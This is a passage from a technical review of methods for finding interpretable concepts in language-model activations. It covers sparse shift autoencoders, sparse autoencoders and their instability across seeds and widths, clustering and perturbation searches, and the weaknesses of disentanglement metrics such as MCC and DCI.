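Joshi and colleagues take many of their test pairs from existing contrastive data sets, although they present the SSAE as a way to avoid carefully matched pairs. From TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, they pair a question and its wrong answer with the same question and its correct answer, and they count truthfulness as the only concept that varies. Supervised methods use this kind of pair to build a steering vector.

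The researchers chose the concepts in the generated word lists themselves, so these experiments can show whether the method separates concepts its designers knew about, but not whether it finds unfamiliar ones in text that is easy to collect. Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts at once are the more relevant test, because a simple average of the differences can fail on them.

### Sorting the data by concept

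Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use collections instead of pairs. The researcher starts with a base data set and filters it for particular concepts, for example by keeping only images of dark red objects. The filter may be noisy. Let F be the set of concepts that a filter involves, t_i the value it aims for in concept i, and σ² the variance of the noise, which they assume is Gaussian. An example with concept values z then becomes more or less common in the filtered set according to

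log(filtered density / base density) = constant − Σ (z_i − t_i)² / 2σ²

where the sum runs over the concepts in F.

The squared terms in the formula help determine the axes. If a data set is filtered for one concept, mixing that concept with another introduces a product of the two that the formula does not contain. But if two concepts are always filtered together, their squares add up to a squared distance, which does not change when the axes are rotated. Rajendran and colleagues therefore require, for any two concepts i and j, a data set filtered for i but not for j. This requirement resembles the coverage condition, with filters instead of changes. They also need the filters and their target values to vary enough.

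Under these conditions, n concepts typically require n + 2 data sets, including the base set. Five concepts would therefore require seven data sets even if the hidden representation had a thousand dimensions, whereas most earlier results in causal representation learning would require about a thousand. The map from the hidden representation to the data can also be nonlinear, which the SSAE does not allow.

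Joshi and colleagues describe this result as recovery up to a linear transformation, but Rajendran and colleagues use a stronger definition, which requires recovering the value of each concept up to order, scale and an added constant. The result depends on a person or process filtering the data by concept, though the learner does not need to know which concepts each filter involves.

To test the theory, Rajendran and colleagues trained a network to distinguish each filtered set from the base set, using a last layer with the quadratic form above. On small synthetic problems, with two to four concepts and at most eight hidden dimensions, the learned values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

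Their experiment with a language model uses known pairs of true and false answers and a single concept, truthfulness, so it does not test the theorem. They replace the usual average difference with a weighted average that gives more weight to pairs similar to the current text. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the ordinary average. It also changed the model's output distribution more than the ordinary average did.

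### Clustering the differences

A simpler approach looks for differences that recur. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, subtract randomly paired activations, group the differences with k-means and use the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. Along some differences, most activations are near zero and a few are very large. These differences tend to produce redundant clusters, so the method gives them less weight, according to the skewness of the activations along them. The researcher chooses only the number of clusters.

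Cornet and colleagues justify this with discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. The best separating direction is proportional to

(Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices. If each group spreads equally in all directions, the matrices drop out and the direction is simply the difference between the means. The method treats the two activations in each pair as such means.

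By that argument, a difference separates two activations, but it may still contain more than one concept. Suppose gender and occupation are binary. Ignoring sign, there are four possible shifts in (gender, occupation): (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). K-means can give each shift its own cluster, and two of the four resulting vectors then change both concepts. The SSAE's sparsity constraint is meant to make it represent the last two shifts as combinations of the first two. Nothing in k-means favours single-concept vectors, and Cornet and colleagues offer no identifiability guarantee.

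The method nevertheless did well on their benchmarks. They tested it on image, text and audio models with 6,144 concept vectors, and for each labelled attribute they measured how well the best single vector predicted it. Clustering had the lowest error among the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, ahead of several kinds of sparse autoencoder. It was also more consistent across runs than most of them. But a method can score well on this measure with one good vector per attribute among thousands, no matter how many of the others mix concepts, and a researcher without labels would still have to find the good ones.

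## Sparse autoencoders and searches by perturbation

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from single activations, so researchers can train it on any large collection of text, without behaviour classes or pairs of texts. But because it doesn't subtract one activation from another, as the SSAE does, it probably has to represent far more concepts than an activation has coordinates.

### The objective

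An SAE turns an activation into a long vector of features and rebuilds the activation from it:

ẑ = σ(Wh + b_enc)
reconstruction = Dẑ + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of ẑ to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss as

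‖h − (Dẑ + b_dec)‖² + μS(ẑ)

where S penalises codes that are not sparse and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add a third term that revives features which never become active.

In the original design, S is the sum of the entries and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Like the ℓ1 bound in the SSAE, this penalty needs decoder columns of fixed length, and it shrinks features that are really active. Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest entries for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features directly.

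All these designs rest on the assumption that the sparsest description of the activations is the one that uses the model's own concepts.

### When the sparsest description is unique

Dictionary learning is an older name for this problem, from signal processing, and the matrix A is the dictionary. Suppose first that we know A, with its columns scaled to length 1, and want to recover z from h = Az. Since A has more columns than rows, infinitely many vectors z fit. But if the columns are nearly perpendicular, at most one of these vectors can be very sparse.

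To see why, let κ be the largest absolute value of a_i · a_j for any two different columns. If z and z′ give the same activation, their difference δ satisfies Aδ = 0. Multiplying by a_i gives

δ_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j) δ_j

so |δ_i| ≤ κ(‖δ‖₁ − |δ_i|), which rearranges to (1 + κ)|δ_i| ≤ κ‖δ‖₁. Adding this up over the s non-zero entries of δ gives (1 + κ)‖δ‖₁ ≤ sκ‖δ‖₁, and therefore

s ≥ 1 + 1/κ

Two codes with at most K active concepts each differ in at most 2K places. If 2K < 1 + 1/κ, an activation therefore has at most one code with K or fewer active concepts. With κ = 0.1, this allows up to five active concepts.

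SAEs use far more features at once than this guarantee covers. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained an SAE with 16,896 features on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, and about 36 features were active per token. A classical result called the Welch bound implies that κ is at least 0.035 for any set of that many directions in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active concepts.

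Compressed sensing theory requires fewer coordinates. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it allows K active concepts out of N to be recovered when the number of coordinates is at least of the order of K log(N/K). For their SAE this is about 221, well below 768, though the theory leaves a constant factor unspecified. However, the theory also requires the restricted isometry property, which means that every small group of columns behaves almost as if the columns were perpendicular.

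Randomly chosen directions usually have this property, but a language model's concepts are not random. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE. If the model represents such related concepts by similar directions, a sparse code can substitute one for another with little loss.

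In practice the dictionary is unknown too, and its uniqueness depends on how the concepts vary. If two concepts are always active together in a fixed ratio, a single direction can replace both. Exclusive alternatives cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that every text mentions one of three colours and one of three shapes, with directions c_i for the colours and s_j for the shapes, and that each is simply on or off. For any vector t,

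(c_i + t) + (s_j − t) = c_i + s_j

so the shifted directions rebuild every activation with the same two active features. Each "colour" direction now contains an arbitrary extra component, and steering from no colour to blue would add it. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, the components no longer cancel and this ambiguity disappears.

### What a single pass misses

An SAE may not find the sparsest code, even if that code is unique. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE trains one encoder to compute the codes for all activations directly. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal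 code for every activation.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder, one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity applied to each entry, is not expressive enough to recover sparse codes optimally. Their theorem applies when at most K concepts are active at once, with K at least 2, and the concepts are projected into fewer dimensions than there are concepts. The encoder falls short even under conditions in which compressed sensing can recover the codes.

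A small example with a ReLU encoder shows why. Three concepts have directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ in a plane, 120° apart, so that a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. At most two concepts are active at once, with positive strengths, so every activation has only one valid code. The encoder should output 1 for the first concept when it is active at strength 1, either alone or with one of the others at strength 1. The activations in these three cases are a₁, −a₃ and −a₂, which don't lie on a line. Where the output is 1, the ReLU's input is also 1, and that input is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. If such a function equals 1 at these three points, it equals 1 everywhere in the plane. The encoder would then output 1 for the first concept even when no concept is active.

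On generated data, sparse coding recovered the true codes and directions better than an SAE did. The comparison on GPT-2 is harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues added a hidden layer to one autoencoder's encoder and kept its decoder linear. This autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately than the SAE and used fewer active features, 31 instead of 36. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 500 features and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the autoencoder with the extra layer and around 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding, the method with the strongest theoretical claim, also scored only about 0.6, which the researchers attribute to poor training.

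These scores measure how easy a feature is to describe. Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a powerful one might compute properties that the language model never uses, and those properties could still score highly.

### Features that depend on the seed and the width

Joshi and colleagues choose their settings by comparing runs from different starting points, and the same comparison can test an SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same feature in the other SAE.

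In SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

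The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the many local optima of the training loss, which would be a failure of the search rather than the objective. But an objective with several equally good solutions would also produce such differences, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

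Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear more closely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model.

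The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features affected the model's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Together, the unstable directions occupied a region of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and this region was similar from run to run, so the directions were not random. In a synthetic model with known features in such a region, the SAEs also found the region but not the individual features. A researcher could then trust the subspace but not any one feature in it, as in the rotation problem of factor analysis.

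Changing the number of features raises another problem, which comparing seeds can't reveal. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

To test whether a smaller SAE's features were complete, they added features to it from a larger SAE. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. Other features made the reconstruction worse when added because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so they had to replace existing features. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once,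 which suggested that the larger SAE had combined concepts.

The sparsity penalty favours such combinations. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can use one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. With nine features, it can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The ℓ1 sum is also lower for combinations. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, the activations of the separate features add up to 2, while a single feature of length 1 along their sum needs an activation of only √2. This happens even if colour and shape are independent.

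The linear encoder of an SSAE can't compute a feature for "blue and square", because that combination is not a linear function of colour and shape. An SAE can learn such features because its encoder has a threshold, and its extra width lets it represent more of them. It could find the same nine combinations in every training run, in which case its features would be stable but not atomic.

To look for combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 "meta-features", using about four for each direction, and explained 55% of their variance. The feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, divided into parts including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature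 from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that larger SAEs combine what smaller ones separate. But 45% of the variance remained unexplained, and a model that stores facts about Einstein may well require a concept for him that contains more than these parts combined. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task, and they don't claim to have found the right level of detail.

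### From a catalogue to a behaviour

Even if an SAE recovered every concept, a researcher who wants to know why a model refuses requests would still have to find the few relevant ones among tens of thousands. Goyal's network selects the relevant concepts during training, because its narrow bottleneck must predict the behaviour class. The SAE loss depends only on the activation and its reconstruction, so training favours features that explain variance, whether or not later layers use them. A rare feature that determines whether the model refuses may explain too little variance for the SAE to learn it.

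The obvious way to choose is to look for features that are active when the concept or the behaviour occurs. But this tests the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. The k-th row of W determines when feature k is active, and the k-th column of D determines what changes when someone raises it. Let g be the gradient, with respect to h, of the log-odds of a response such as "yes". Adding λ times the feature's direction changes the log-odds by approximately

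λ g · De_k

and this can be zero for a feature that predicts the response perfectly.

For example, a feature might be active whenever a biography contains the word "he", while the later layers use a different direction for gender. The feature would detect male biographies very well, but changing it would not change the model's estimate of the person's income. Conversely, a direction that strongly affects the answer may belong to a feature whose activity is hard to describe. Finding out which features control a behaviour therefore requires intervening on each candidate, or at least estimating g.

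Gerasimov and colleagues' removal experiments are interventions, but they measure the average effect on predicting ordinary text. A feature that matters only for one kind of request could barely change that average.

### Two proposals with stated guarantees

Two recent proposals try to give the SAE's sparsity assumption a firmer basis. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from next-word prediction. They assume that a set of discrete concepts generates both the text x and the next token y, and that y depends on x only through these concepts. Let π be the vector that lists log p(z_i = v | x) for every concept i and each of its possible values v. With two genders and three occupation levels, π has five entries. The main theorem states that

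h ≈ Gπ + b

for some fixed matrix G and vector b. On this account, a language model's final activation mixes the logarithms of the probabilities that the text gives to each concept value.

The theorem has three conditions. The first is the diversity condition discussed earlier, applied to the vectors the model uses to score tokens. The second is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. The third is that the distribution of the concepts given one next token is very close to their distribution given any other, and gets closer as the text determines the concepts more fully.

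Liu and colleagues consider the third condition reasonable because each token involves only a few concepts. But a single concept is enough to break it. If the next word is "he", the person is probably male, and if it is "she", the person is probably female, so the two distributions are far apart. The condition also undermines the result. In the proof, the concepts enter through the expression

Σ_z [p(z | y₁) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | x)

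for two tokens y₁ and y₀, and a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that under the third condition this expression tends to zero. The activation would then approach a constant, for which the theorem's approximation holds trivially.

Even if the formula holds, many ways of undoing the mixing fit it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They add a sparsity penalty to choose among these solutions. Their autoencoder resembles an SAE, but it replaces the ReLU with a normalisation step and applies the penalty to an approximate exponential of ẑ instead of ẑ itself. It uses the exponential because a log-probability of zero means certainty, so a zero in ẑ marks an active concept value.

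This penalty suits the theory less well than it seems to. The probabilities of each concept's values add up to 1, so the sum of all the entries equals the number of concepts, whatever the text. With binary concepts, about half of the entries are active at any time, which is not sparse.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts that have contrasting word pairs. They then measured how well their learned features correlated with the classifiers' scores, using models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. Their best variant reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for three kinds of SAE. Part of this difference may come from the ReLU, since a feature that is zero for half the texts can't reflect differences in score among those texts. Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on small samples from 113 other data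 sets. Their features often did better than the SAEs' there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The second proposal keeps the SAE and justifies sparsity by causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) applies this principle to models that generate images from text. It arranges concepts in levels and treats a higher-level concept as an effect of lower-level ones. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in certain arrangements, so "bicycle" selects among combinations of its parts.

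Their theorem shows that each visual concept can be recovered up to order and an invertible distortion. It requires that the image contain all the information about the concepts, that the densities be smooth, and that changes in a higher-level concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways. The central condition is that, for each lower-level concept, some of the higher-level concepts it influences share no other influence.

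This is the same as the coverage condition, except that it applies to connections between concepts instead of changes. For any two lower-level concepts i and j, some higher-level concept must depend on i but not on j. Kong and colleagues give the example of a knight and a horse, which a learner will merge into one concept if they always occur together.

The proof first identifies which group of top-level visual concepts each part of the text prompt influences, then uses the overlaps between groups to isolate single concepts. These concepts are then used in place of the prompt to identify those one level down. The learned model must also reproduce the distribution of the images and give no concept more direct influences than it really has.

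Training an SAE does not meet these requirements, because it limits how many features are active in one activation, while the theorem requires a limit on how many connections each concept has in the causal graph. Kong and colleagues describe TopK SAEs as an approximation to their condition. They train one at each of three stages of image generation and then use a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features.

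The results fit the idea of levels. Switching off the most active feature at an early, noisy stage changed the whole picture, but at a late stage it changed almost nothing. In a picture of a cat, one early feature controlled the entire face and a later one only the eyes. Very weak sparsity produced a dense graph that was hard to read, and very strong sparsity left too few connections to explain the picture. The experiments do not test whether the features are the true ones, because there are no known concepts to compare them with, and they do not include a language model.

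### Searching by effect

Another kind of search looks for directions by their effect on the model. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes work by Mack, Panickssery and Turner that optimises changes to a model's internals without labels, and so learns small modifications of its weights that bring out distinct, interpretable behaviours.

The simplest version of such a search learns a single vector θ. It adds θ to the activations at an early layer and compares the activations at a later layer with the ones the model computes without the addition. Let h_t(θ) be the later activation at token t. The search then solves

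maximise Σ_t ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where the sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. To find further vectors, it repeats the optimisation and requires each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The same objective works for a low-rank adapter, a restricted change to a weight matrix, which lets the added vector depend on the text.

The length R needs tuning, because the model's answer stays the same if R is too small and becomes gibberish if R is too large. Unlike an SAE, this search needs only a few prompts, and it ignores directions that the later layers don't respond to. Researchers also don't have to name a behaviour in advance, so the search can find responses nobody thought to look for.

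However, a large effect doesn't imply a single concept. For small R, the change at the later layer is approximately Jθ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to θ. Suppose that gender and occupation have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1 at the early layer, and let b₁ = Ja₁ and b₂ = Ja₂ be their effects at the later one. A vector of length 1 at an angle φ between them produces a squared change of

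cos²φ ‖b₁‖² + sin²φ ‖b₂‖² + 2 sin φ cos φ (b₁ · b₂)

If both effects have length 1 and b₁ · b₂ = 0.5, either concept alone scores 1, but an equal mixture scores 1.5. The search selects the mixture, and the next perpendicular vector in this plane is the difference between the two concepts. Effects are likely to overlap when two concepts influence the same answer, as gender and occupation do in the salary example, so the search is especially prone to mixing the concepts that mediate a behaviour.

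This approximation breaks down when R is large enough to change the text. The objective can then have many local maxima, and different starting points can lead to different vectors. The objective also doesn't require the perturbed activations to resemble any that real texts produce, so a vector can reveal something the model is capable of without explaining what the model normally does. The search measures change at a later layer, and some of that change may not affect the output.

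Mallavarapu and Gu find directions without artificial perturbations. They sample 30 answers to the same prompt and average the activations over each answer. They then use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these averages vary most, and keep the first two. To name a direction, they add it to and subtract it from the model's activations, and a second language model labels the difference between the resulting texts with a word such as "formality".

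The group compared these labels with the stylistic controls that eight people said they wanted for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the labels matched a requested control, compared with 38% when the group analysed embeddings of the texts instead of activations. A match only required similar embeddings, so "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" counted as equal. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, 35% of the labels matched, apparently because its answers varied more in format than in style.

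Repeated runs on Qwen mostly found the same styles. But principal components can be stable and still mix concepts. If two concepts have equal variance, perpendicular directions of equal length and nonzero correlation, the components are their sum and their difference. For example, if a model's more formal answers also tend to be longer, the first component would combine formality with length, and the judge might call it just "formality".

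## How recovery of known factors is scored

Researchers test whether a method separates concepts or mixes them by running it on data whose factors they already know and comparing the learned dimensions with those factors. What they can conclude depends on where the known factors come from and how they score the match.

### Where the true factors come from

In fully synthetic data, a researcher draws the factors at random and computes the observations from them with a chosen mixing function. Goyal and colleagues generate 20,000 examples with two or three Gaussian factors. Their linear function for two factors produces six numbers:

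(2z₁, 5z₂, z₁ + z₂, 2z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + 4z₂, 3z₁ − 2z₂)

They also use two nonlinear functions, one in which each number depends on a single factor and one in which each number depends on both. An autoencoder then compresses the numbers, and its output takes the place of the activation h.

Synthetic data can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not that language models satisfy those assumptions. The mixing function determines how hard the test is. In the list above, the first two numbers are already the separate factors. Both nonlinear functions for two factors are also easy to undo, because a linear formula recovers z₁ and z₂ from two of the numbers in each list.

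Semi-synthetic data combine real text with rule-made labels. Goyal and colleagues take biographies with recorded genders and use US salary statistics to assign each occupation to one of three levels. A rule then turns gender and occupation level into the four behaviour classes. The language model processes the biographies, but its answers are not used, so this setup tests whether a method can find the two factors among everything the model encodes about a person, not whether they drive its behaviour. Goyal and colleagues also chose the size of their network by its disentanglement score on validation data, which is impossible when the true factors are unknown.

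Generating text from a grammar gives more control over it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labelled passive, past, neutral and news. They can control how correlated two concepts are by repeating sentences that combine them. They also check that linear classifiers can read each concept from the activations, so a method's failure to find a concept can't be explained by its absence from the model. However, the sentences cover a narrow range and vary in only four concepts, all of them categorical.

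Human-annotated text is the test data closest to ordinary use. Joshi and colleagues test sparse shift autoencoders on biographies annotated with gender and profession, among other data. However, a dimension that tracks a concept nobody annotated gets no credit. If a data set labels only one concept, such as truthfulness, a score can show that some dimension tracks it, but not that the method separates it from other concepts.

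### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each true factor with a different learned dimension and averages the correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|

The maximum runs over all one-to-one matchings π. The order, sign and scale of the learned dimensions don't affect the result, so recovering the factors up to permutation and scaling gives an MCC of 1. A variant uses rank correlations, which are also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of a factor's values.

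If a method learns two independent factors of equal variance rotated by 45°, its learned dimensions are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with either factor, so the MCC is about 0.71 even though every learned dimension mixes the two factors equally.

When two factors are rotated by an angle θ, the MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which is never below 0.71. A method that found the right plane but chose its axes at random would score (4/π) sin 45°, or about 0.90, on average, so a score of 0.90 is weak evidence on its own that a method has separated the two factors. With more factors, a random rotation scores lower because each learned dimension mixes more of them.

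### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, start from a probe that predicts each true factor from all the learned dimensions. Let r_ij be the importance of learned dimension i for predicting factor j. For a linear probe this can be the absolute size of the weight. Disentanglement measures how far each dimension serves a single factor. It uses the shares within a row,

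P_ij = r_ij / Σ_k r_ik

and gives dimension i the score

1 + Σ_j P_ij log_d P_ij

The overall score averages the scores of the dimensions, weighting each by its total importance. The logarithm has base d, the number of factors, so that a dimension equally important for all d factors scores exactly 0. With natural logarithms and four factors, it would score −0.39.

Suppose the importances of two factors are (0.9, 0.1) for the first learned dimension and (0.2, 0.8) for the second. With entropy in base 2, the first dimension scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and the second scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Both rows have the same total, so disentanglement is the average of the two scores, 0.40. This is low for dimensions that each depend mostly on one factor. To score 0.9 with two factors, a dimension can have only about 1.3% of its importance on the other factor.

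Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, so it measures whether each factor depends on a single learned dimension. Its logarithm has base d̂, the number of learned dimensions. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

The table gives the scores for rotations of two independent factors, using a linear probe and absolute weights. Completeness equals disentanglement in every row.

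| Rotation | MCC | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Disentanglement reacts strongly to small rotations that barely change the MCC. Informativeness stays at 1 because a linear probe can undo any rotation.

### Which scores match which grade of recovery

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, add a score called explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still extract the factors. They train a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the loss against capacity. Explicitness is

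1 − (area between the curve and its lowest point) / (½ · capacity range · loss range)

where the loss range runs from that of a simple guess to the best possible loss. The score is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line over the whole range. A further score, size, is just d/d̂.

If the simplest probe is linear and there are as many learned dimensions as factors, the pattern of perfect scores indicates the grade of recovery:

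| Scores equal to 1 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness | Up to permutation and scaling |
| Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness | Up to permutation and a separate distortion of each factor |
| Informativeness and explicitness | Up to an invertible linear map |

The first two rows also require that the probe ignores any dimension with an importance of zero. Eastwood and colleagues point out that some common importance measures don't guarantee this, because the importance of a dimension that helps on some examples and hurts on others can average out to zero.

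The earlier encoder that reverses gender for high and low earners fits none of the rows. If all six combinations of gender and occupation are equally common, a linear classifier can recover gender from the encoder's output for only two thirds of people, while a more flexible classifier can recover it for everyone. Informativeness can then reach 1, but explicitness, disentanglement and completeness cannot.

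Real scores are rarely exactly 1, and the proofs give no threshold for what is close enough. The lowest score can still hint at what went wrong. For example, Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement with low completeness in sparse autoencoders. This pattern means that a method has split individual concepts among several features but has not mixed different concepts in the same feature.

### Correlated and missing factors

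In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examine these scores. They found that of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the learned dimensions explains. They constructed encoders instead of training them, making some perfect and some mixed by design, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

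Correlated factors inflate the MCC. Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and each learned dimension adds a fraction ε of the other factor:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂
ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂

The MCC is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With the same amount of mixing (ε = 0.5), the score is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for factors with correlation ρ = 0.9. In the group's experiments, mixed encoders scored as high as 0.97. Disentanglement, by contrast, fell close to zero for any substantial mixing, which makes moderate mixing hard to tell from severe mixing.

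The group recommends R² for correlated factors. But if the regression is linear, R² is 1 for every invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it can only test recovery up to an affine map. Where the data allow it, a better remedy is to correlate the concepts in the training sentences and compute the MCC on test sentences in which they are uncorrelated, as Mueller and colleagues do.

Missing factors can also go unnoticed. If an encoder has fewer dimensions than there are factors, the usual matching leaves some factors out, and the average covers only the matched pairs. An encoder that kept only one factor still had an MCC of 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that dropping factors leaves the disentanglement score at 1, but also reports an experiment in which the score declines. The normalisation may explain this discrepancy. In the proof, the importances for a dropped factor shrink to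 zero and no longer count. Eastwood and colleagues instead rescale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, so even a factor that no dimension predicts keeps its full weight.

The group considers MCC, R² and disentanglement all reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many dimensions as factors. It measures mixing by the condition number of the matrix, which describes how unevenly the matrix stretches space, and equates a condition number of 1 with perfect recovery. But a 45° rotation also has a condition number of 1, and it mixes two factors as thoroughly as possible, which calls for more caution about MCC.

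### More dimensions than factors

A wide code offers many candidates for each match, and some will correlate with a factor by chance. If the learned dimensions are pure noise and there are N labelled examples, the best of d̂ candidates has an expected correlation of about

√(2 log d̂ / N)

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for noise with half as many dimensions as examples, well above the 0.48 that this formula predicts. Their predicted values match a code of ten dimensions, which here means 20 examples. They attribute the gap to small samples and warn against using MCC whenever the ratio of dimensions to examples, d̂/N, exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support a fixed threshold for that ratio, because the number of dimensions enters only through its logarithm. For 1,000 dimensions and 150 examples, the predicted MCC is only 0.30, even though the ratio is almost 7.

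Their advice to report the score of a random encoder of the same size is sound in either case. Mueller and colleagues avoid most of the problem by choosing the best feature for each concept on training data and measuring its correlation with that concept on test data. Their version of MCC also allows one feature to be matched to several concepts.

MCC can be too low as well as too high. If an encoder represents a factor by its sine and cosine, the two together determine the factor, but neither correlates with it perfectly. In tests, the group spread each factor over more dimensions without losing information, and MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65. For linearly mixed codes, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, even though the wider codes were no purer.

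Completeness depends on the logarithm of the code's width. A concept spread evenly over ten features scores 0 if the code has only those ten features, but about 0.78 if it has 32,000. Completeness scores for a narrow bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder are therefore not directly comparable.

Goyal and colleagues compare a sparse autoencoder with their two-dimensional code by scoring the autoencoder three times: with all its features, with only the two that best predict the behaviour class, and with the best feature for each true factor. Choosing the best feature for each factor relies on the concept labels.

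### Discrete factors

Most of the known factors in these tests are categories, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues leave out of their analysis. If a model represents gender on a continuous scale but the labels record only two values, even a perfect match with the model's representation scores an MCC below 1. For a Gaussian variable whose label records only its sign, the correlation between the two is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

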